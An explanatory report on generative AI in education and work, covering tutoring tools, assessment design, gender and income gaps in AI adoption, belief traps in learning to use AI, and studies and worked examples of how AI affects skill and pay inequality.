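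Tutoring tools with guardrails seem to avoid both problems, because everyone can practise with AI without having it do the work for them. The tutoring version in the Turkish trial did little or no harm to later exam results. Teachers may still need to be involved. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Students who had AI support plus feedback from the AI tool and lecturers did best, while those who had only AI scored lowest and were the most confident.

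But students can easily abandon a tutor that withholds answers. In the Turkish trial, researchers decided who used which tool. Outside a trial, a student with a graded problem set can close the university's tutor and open a chatbot that solves every problem. If half the class does this, the students who stay with the tutor will get lower marks even though they learn more. Providing a safer tool therefore doesn't end the pressure to keep up with classmates who use chatbots, as long as marks depend on unsupervised work.

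Changing assessment can influence how students use AI in ways that a ban can't. In August 2026 the government of New South Wales, Australia, asked its assessment authority to consider pausing unsupervised take-home tasks in schools while it reviewed AI's effects on learning and on the state's school-leaving certificate. If the final mark comes from a supervised exam, a student who lets a chatbot do her practice will tend to fall in the rankings, and one who uses an AI tutor to understand the problems may rise. The fear of falling behind then pushes students towards the tool that teaches them more, and the university has to supervise only the exam.

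Supervised exams also have drawbacks. Some students in HEPI's survey complained that their exams had become harder without any extra support, and a three-hour exam can't replace a dissertation or a large programming project. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend setting some assessments without AI and others in which students are expected to use it. A statistics course could test regression by hand in an exam room, then give everyone the same AI agent for a four-week project and ask each student to defend the results in person. Students who had avoided AI until then would have to learn it for the project, but the whole class would be learning the same agent, with a teacher to ask and time to practise.

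## Who gets access to AI skills, and who gains from them

A university that gives every student the same AI account removes only one difference between them. Some students will still have more time to practise, and some will meet employers who care more about what they have learned. A person has to get through four steps to gain from AI skills.

| Step | What a person needs | What can stop her |
|---|---|---|
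| Tool | A good AI tool and a device to run it on | She can only afford the free version |
| Practice | Time to use it, and permission | Her employer blocks it, or her evenings go to her children |
| Skill | Enough practice to get good results | She gives up after a few bad answers |
| Reward | Someone who pays or promotes her for it | Her manager thinks less of people who use AI |

Small gaps between groups grow with each step. If 90% of one group and 80% of another got through each of four steps, 66% and 41% would reach the end, so a gap of 10 percentage points would grow to 25. Help with one step also does little for people stuck at another. For example, an office assistant can't use a free subscription at work if the employer blocks the website.

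### Whether women still use AI less than men

Researchers have measured the gap in AI use between men and women more often than any other. Otis, Koning and their co-authors pooled 18 studies and found that women were 20% less likely than men to use generative AI, according to eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*. A 2026 update by Cranney, Delecourt and Koning draws on 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Ethier (2026) reports in *Harvard Research* that 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used AI in the studies that cover both sexes.

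Ethier describes this as a gap of 22%, meaning that men are 22% more likely than women to use AI. Women are therefore 18% less likely than men to use it, a slightly smaller gap than the earlier 20%. The pooled figure combines old and recent surveys. The gap has narrowed over time, but it has stayed at about 16% since early 2025.

In the United States, the gap between men and women in overall chatbot use has closed. Pew Research Center (2026), an American research organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots. Two years earlier, men led by 11 percentage points. Some of the change may come from how Pew asked the question. It used to ask whether people had ever used a chatbot, and it asked only those who had heard of chatbots.

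But American men still use chatbots more often. In the same survey, 27% of men and 20% of women used them daily. Men and women were equally likely to use ChatGPT, but 22% of men and 13% of women used Copilot, which many people get through their employer. Ethier reports from web traffic data that women also spend less time than men on the ten most visited AI tools, and that the gap is widening for the most advanced products. By mid-2026, American men and women therefore differed more in how much they practised with AI tools than in whether they had one.

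British survey data in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) suggest that the gap closes faster at work than at home.

| Frequent use of generative AI | Men | Women | Gap in points | How much likelier men were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, 2023 | 14.3% | 9.7% | 4.6 | 47% |
| Personal, 2024 | 20.4% | 14.7% | 5.7 | 39% |
| Work, 2023 | 11.5% | 8.0% | 3.5 | 44% |
| Work, 2024 | 15.2% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 17% |

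The gap between men and women in personal use grew in percentage points but shrank in relative terms, because use rose quickly among both. The gap at work shrank by both measures, possibly because an employer who introduces a tool gives all staff the same occasion to use it, while practice at home depends more on free time and interest.

### Why women practise less

Women are less likely than men to use ChatGPT for work, and differences in their jobs explain little of this gap. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers between November 2023 and January 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT for work than men in the same occupation. The gap remained even among coworkers who did similar tasks.

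*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports a gap of 4.1 points across 35 European countries in 2024, or 4.4 points after adjusting for occupation, computer use and the kind of tasks people did. The European gap is smaller than the Danish one, probably because it covers all workers, including many whose jobs offer little use for AI. The paper also cites later research that found much smaller differences by late 2025, so some of the gap may have been a delay in adoption.

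Equal access does not seem to be enough for women and men to use AI equally. eWeek mentions a study in Kenya in which women still used AI less than men after researchers had given both the same access.

The Danish workers named employer restrictions and a need for training as their main obstacles. Coworkers in one office usually face the same restrictions, so these can explain the gap between women and men only if the two groups respond differently. The Norwegian experiment that showed each student one AI rule provides evidence that they do, since a ban deterred women much more than men. The same rule can therefore reduce women's practice with AI more than men's.

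*Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024), a study at a leading business school, found that the best female students were particularly likely to avoid AI. In some courses, they may be right. A student who already gets top marks has little to gain from AI help with her essays, and she gets writing practice that classmates who use AI miss. But she graduates with less experience of a tool that employers may expect her to know.

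Women also worry more about AI. In Pew's survey, 33% of women expected AI to affect them badly over the next 20 years and 17% expected it to affect them well, while men were almost evenly divided. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, the widest gap between men's and women's personal use, 48.9 percentage points, was among people who saw AI as a risk to mental health and rated their own digital skills highly. Chance probably inflates that figure, because it is the largest of many comparisons between small groups. Still, a lack of digital skills can't explain why these women use AI so much less than men with the same worry.

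### One CV under two names

Some women may avoid AI because they expect others to judge them for using it. Zehra Chatoo, founder of the British think tank Code For Good Now, tested in 2026 whether that fear is realistic. She showed 1,000 UK adults the same CV for a marketing job and told them the candidate had used AI to write it. Half saw the name Emily Clarke, and half saw James Clarke.

Pringle (2026), in *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman*, reports that readers were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt her competence, although their CVs were identical. One reader wrote that Emily "can't even write a CV herself", while another wrote that James "just needed a bit of help". Among Generation Z men, 3.5 times as many called Emily's CV weak as called James's weak.

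These ratios are hard to interpret without the percentages behind them. A rise of 22% could mean that 61% of readers distrusted Emily and 50% distrusted James, or that 6.1% and 5% did. The result for young men is even less reliable. A sample of 1,000 British adults would include roughly 90 young men, or 45 for each name, so a few answers could produce the whole difference.

More seriously, Chatoo's published account describes no comparison with a CV written without AI, so readers might have trusted Emily less even if AI had not been involved. The readers were also members of the public, not recruiters, and Chatoo sells a training programme that addresses the penalty she reports.

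In the earlier experiment on identical code, reported in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues asked 1,026 engineers to judge the competence of the code's supposed author, who was described as a man or a woman, working with or without help from AI. The penalty for using AI was larger for women and for older workers.

Dataconomy (2025) gives the average ratings, on an 11-point scale. If the groups were of equal size, they imply the following.

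| Supposed author | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Woman | 6.6 | 5.8 |

The unrounded gap between a man and a woman who both used AI is about 0.8 points, and nearly half of it was there without AI. Anyone who compared only AI users, as Chatoo did, would attribute the whole gap to AI. The rest of the gap supports Chatoo's claim that using AI hurts women more, though the evidence on this is mixed, as noted earlier.

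Disapproval of AI use lowers the reward for women who use AI openly, and those who expect disapproval may practise less. But using AI to write a CV is different from being good with AI at work, and recruiters in the experiment by Stephany and colleagues mostly favoured candidates who listed AI skills.

Women have probably lost little pay so far by using AI less. Even if every user in Denmark earned 2% more, the upper limit of Humlum and Vestergaard's later estimates, a 16-point gap in use would widen the average pay gap between men and women by only about 0.3 percentage points. The jobs women do may matter more. Pringle cites a Brookings study in which women held 86% of the jobs that combine high exposure to AI with little capacity to adapt. Fortune (2026) reports that employment has grown more slowly for women than for men in the American payroll data on workers aged 22 to 25.

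### Income, education, rank and country

Income divides Americans more than gender does. The table shows Pew's results for three income groups.

| Family income | Use chatbots | Have heard a lot about chatbots | Expect AI to affect them well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 41% | 36% | 17% |
| Middle | 49% | 44% | 22% |
| Upper | 66% | 59% | 34% |

Price alone can't explain why 59% of people with lower incomes don't use chatbots, since free versions exist. The gap in use between income groups seems to arise mainly from differences in practice. People with higher incomes are more likely to have office jobs where they can practise during working hours, often with a tool the employer pays for. Even within the exposed occupations in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that ChatGPT users had earned slightly more than non-users before the tool came out.

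Money matters more for access to the best tools. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which a low-income family may not be able to spare. Practising with agents can cost far more. The engineer in the earlier example, who used 40 million tokens a month, would pay $200 a month at $5 per million. An employer may gladly pay that for a programmer, but someone between jobs who wants to learn the same skill has to pay it herself.

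A gap in basic use can close quickly. In 2024 HEPI found that 58% of British students from the most privileged backgrounds used AI for assessed work, compared with 51% of those from the least privileged. By the 2026 survey nearly all students used it, so little gap in use could remain. Students can still differ in which version they pay for and in what they learned about AI at school.

Seniority also affects how much people can practise. In a PwC survey, 72% of senior executives but only 51% of non-managers said they had the learning resources they needed. Respondents may not have been thinking of AI, and PwC, which advises executives, has reason to publicise a shortage of training. But the difference is plausible, because an executive can usually keep an afternoon free to try a new tool, while a call-centre worker has another customer waiting. Even so, executives in the survey by Yotzov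 and colleagues spent little time on AI.

The gap between countries often begins with access to the tools. Microsoft estimated from usage data that about 25% of working-age people in the richer countries of the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the Global South. The gap had widened slightly in six months. People without a reliable internet connection cannot use even a free chatbot, and a $20 subscription takes a much larger share of an average wage in Nigeria than in Norway.

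### Why people stop too soon

Someone with a good tool and time to practise can still give up before becoming skilled. In *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this a belief trap. The person underestimates the tool and stops using it, so they never have the experiences that would correct their opinion.

Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of questions well. A person who gives up if the first answer is bad has a 30% chance of quitting. If she gives up only after two bad answers in a row, the chance that she quits after her first two questions is 9%. After quitting, she may believe for years that the chatbot is useless, although it would have helped her most of the time.

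People also differ in how much they learn from each attempt to use an AI tool. A bookkeeper who asks about a tax rule she knows can tell whether the answer is right. Someone who knows less about tax, or finds the answer hard to read, may be unsure whether the tool failed or she asked the wrong question. She needs more attempts to find out what the tool can do.

Ma and colleagues estimated these differences from the browsing records of thousands of Americans in the six months after ChatGPT came out. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between ChatGPT and a search engine. She starts with a guess about how useful ChatGPT is and adjusts it after each use. The researchers used the recorded choices to infer how much people gained from each use and how fast they learned.

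| Group | Gain from each use | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Men, younger people, workers in exposed occupations | Higher | Faster |
| People without college education, non-white people, people with weaker English | Higher | Slower |

Each row compares a group with the rest of the sample. Some of the people who had the most to gain were therefore slow to notice it. Ma and colleagues suggest that ready-made answers help people with less education or weaker English more because they get less from a search engine, where they have to filter and combine the results themselves.

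The researchers then simulated a typical slow learner and a typical fast learner, each with 16 chances a day to use ChatGPT. They counted a learner as trapped if, after a year, she was less than 1% as likely to use ChatGPT as she would be if she knew its true value. The slow learner was trapped much more often, even when both got the same benefit from each use. The researchers also calculated what it would take to lower her risk to the fast learner's.

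| Remedy | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Practice at the start | 200 to 400 uses, or less than 25 days of ordinary searching |
| Reading news about AI at the average rate | 2 to 4 years |
| A more useful tool | 300% to 1,000% more benefit |
| A tool that is easier to learn from | Learning 10 to 50 times as fast |

"Training" in this simulation means using the tool many times without a teacher, and no real slow learner did the 300 exercises. A good course might need fewer exercises, because a teacher can explain why an answer went wrong. The estimates also depend on the model. In one alternative version in the appendix, people with weaker English learn faster, not slower.

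Later surveys suggest that many people escape or avoid this trap. In Pew's survey, 49% of Black and Hispanic adults used chatbots in 2026, compared with 46% of white adults, and women had nearly caught up with men. The tools have improved greatly since early 2023, and people now see colleagues and relatives use them. But people with lower incomes are still less likely to use chatbots, and Pew counts someone who opens one twice a year as a user, even if she has learned almost nothing about it.

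An experiment in the Danish survey supports the finding that reading about AI does little to increase its use. Humlum and Vestergaard told some workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. The information changed the workers' beliefs, which were still different two weeks later, but had little effect on how many took up the tool. Low expectations are therefore not the only obstacle. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Humlum works, 50% to 60% of the workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time for a task did not intend to use it for that task.

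Those workers were not in a belief trap, since they already thought well of the tool. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that clear guidelines and training from employers would do more to spread its use. Paid hours of practice on a worker's own tasks would help with both problems by giving her permission to use the tool and enough attempts to judge it. Fear of falling behind can have a similar effect, because a worker who expects her colleagues to overtake her has a reason to continue after a disappointing first week.

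### What happens when everyone has the same assistant

An experiment in Argentina suggests that AI mainly helps people who are behind, which makes unequal access matter more because those without it have more to gain. Between September and November 2025, Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 to answer an email from an imaginary boss. The boss described a problem in a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop and attached a report with text, a figure and a table. Participants had to find the cause and propose a solution.

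The researchers compared 654 people who had finished more than half of a degree or similar course after school with 520 who had less education. About half of each group, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Content counted for two-thirds of the score and writing for one-third. The table gives the results in standard deviations above the average of the less educated group without AI.

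| Education | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | 0 | 1.242 | 1.242 |
| More | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.834 |
| Gap | 0.548 | 0.139 | |

The AI assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap in scores between more and less educated people. Less educated people with the assistant did far better than more educated people without it. Scores still varied widely among AI users, so the gap did not narrow simply because everyone reached the maximum. About 13% of those who were supposed to work without AI seem to have used it anyway, so the true gains were probably somewhat larger.

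An AI model graded the answers, and it might have favoured text written by another AI. To check for this, two economics students graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used the assistant. Their grades largely agreed with the model's.

Everyone then answered questions about the task without AI. The less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they kept a little of their gain. But they scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than the more educated people who had used it. A later version of the paper by Cruces and colleagues adds that heavy users of the assistant did much better on these questions only if they had also put sustained effort into the task.

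The experiment made the first two steps equal by giving everyone in the AI group the same tool, an introduction to it and time to use it. Outside the experiment, these differ from person to person. Among the less educated participants, 68% had used AI before, compared with 77% of the more educated. The less educated were also harder to recruit, partly because the task required a personal computer, so someone with only a phone would not have benefited from this assistant.

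Most similar experiments have found that AI helps weaker workers most. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and by at least 30% among novices. But they also cite a trial of AI business advice in Kenya, in which entrepreneurs who had been doing well improved while those who had been doing badly got worse. The Argentine report contained everything needed to answer the email, while the entrepreneurs had to judge which advice suited their businesses. AI may narrow gaps less when the hard part of a task is judging the AI's advice.

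### How equal performance can go with unequal incomes

Closer scores do not necessarily mean closer pay. In the Argentine experiment, they could not bring pay closer between education groups, because Cruces and colleagues ranked participants only against others in the same education group and with the same access to AI. They paid the top third the full bonus, the middle third half and the rest nothing, so average pay was the same in every group even though performance differed greatly. The researchers chose this scheme partly for fairness, but some real employers also pay bonuses by rank.

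The economist Guy Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, raises the broader objection that everyone in these experiments does the same task, while workers with different pay usually do different tasks. For example, a junior lawyer drafts memos, and a partner looks after clients. If AI makes their memos equally good, we would still know little about what either will earn, since the firm may no longer need the junior to write any. The experiments also give everyone AI as a helper, so they can't show what happens when an employer uses it instead of a worker.

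Suppose a claims office employs five assistants with degrees and five without. AI makes all of them faster and narrows the gap between the two groups. The office cuts its prices and attracts enough extra claims to keep its revenue the same, but it still needs fewer assistants.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a day, assistant with a degree | 10 | 15 |
| Claims a day, assistant without one | 6 | 14 |
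| Assistants | 10 | 8 |
| Claims a day, whole office | 80 | 116 |
| Pay with a degree | £30,000 | £26,000 |
| Pay without one | £24,000 | £26,000 |
| Cost of wages and AI | £270,000 | £220,000 |
| Owner's income | £100,000 | £150,000 |

The eight remaining assistants now all earn the same, because more people can do the job well and the owner no longer has to pay extra for a degree. Two assistants have lost their jobs, and the owner earns 5.8 times as much as the lowest-paid assistant, up from 4.2 times. A researcher who studied only the remaining eight would miss both changes and conclude that AI had reduced inequality. If rival offices force the owner to cut prices further, customers will get the £50,000 instead.

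When owners do keep such gains, most of the money goes to people who are already wealthy. According to a speech published by the BIS, an international organisation of central banks, the richest tenth of American households hold 59% of wealth, while the poorer half hold less than 3%.

AI can also reduce inequality across the economy by opening better jobs to more people, which Althoff and Reichardt (2026) call simplification. If claims work no longer requires a degree, a shop assistant on £21,000 can apply for a claims job that pays £26,000. Althoff and Reichardt conclude that AI lowers inequality overall, but less than it could, because workers with fewer skills find it hardest to adopt. Better access to tools and practice would make adoption easier for them.

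Lichtinger and Hosseini estimate that AI raises productivity most in occupations that require a lot of expertise, which would widen pay gaps, but also makes those occupations easier to enter, which would narrow the gaps. Lichtinger considers the net effect an open question.

Who gains may also change as AI gets better. In the model in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026), inequality often falls at first and then rises. A simple example, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Ana and Ben analyse contracts and then negotiate them, and the value of their work is their analysis score multiplied by their negotiation score. Ana scores 10 on both. Ben scores 4 on analysis and 6 on negotiation. Either can use AI for the analysis if it scores higher than they do.

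| AI's analysis score | Value of Ana's work | Value of Ben's work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 24 | 76 |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 200 | 120 | 80 |

An AI as good as Ana helps only Ben, so the gap nearly halves. An AI twice as good helps both, but Ana gains more because she negotiates better. Most experiments that found AI narrowed the gap used much weaker models than those available in late 2026, so their results may resemble the middle row more than the last.

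In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) likewise find that better AI tools can raise productivity without steadily reducing wage inequality. They stress that education and training affect the outcome, and that people need other advanced skills as well as AI expertise. In Ben's case, for example, one more point in negotiation would have added 4 to the value of his work before AI, but it adds 20 with the best AI. Once he can use the tool, a course in negotiation would help him more than another course in AI.
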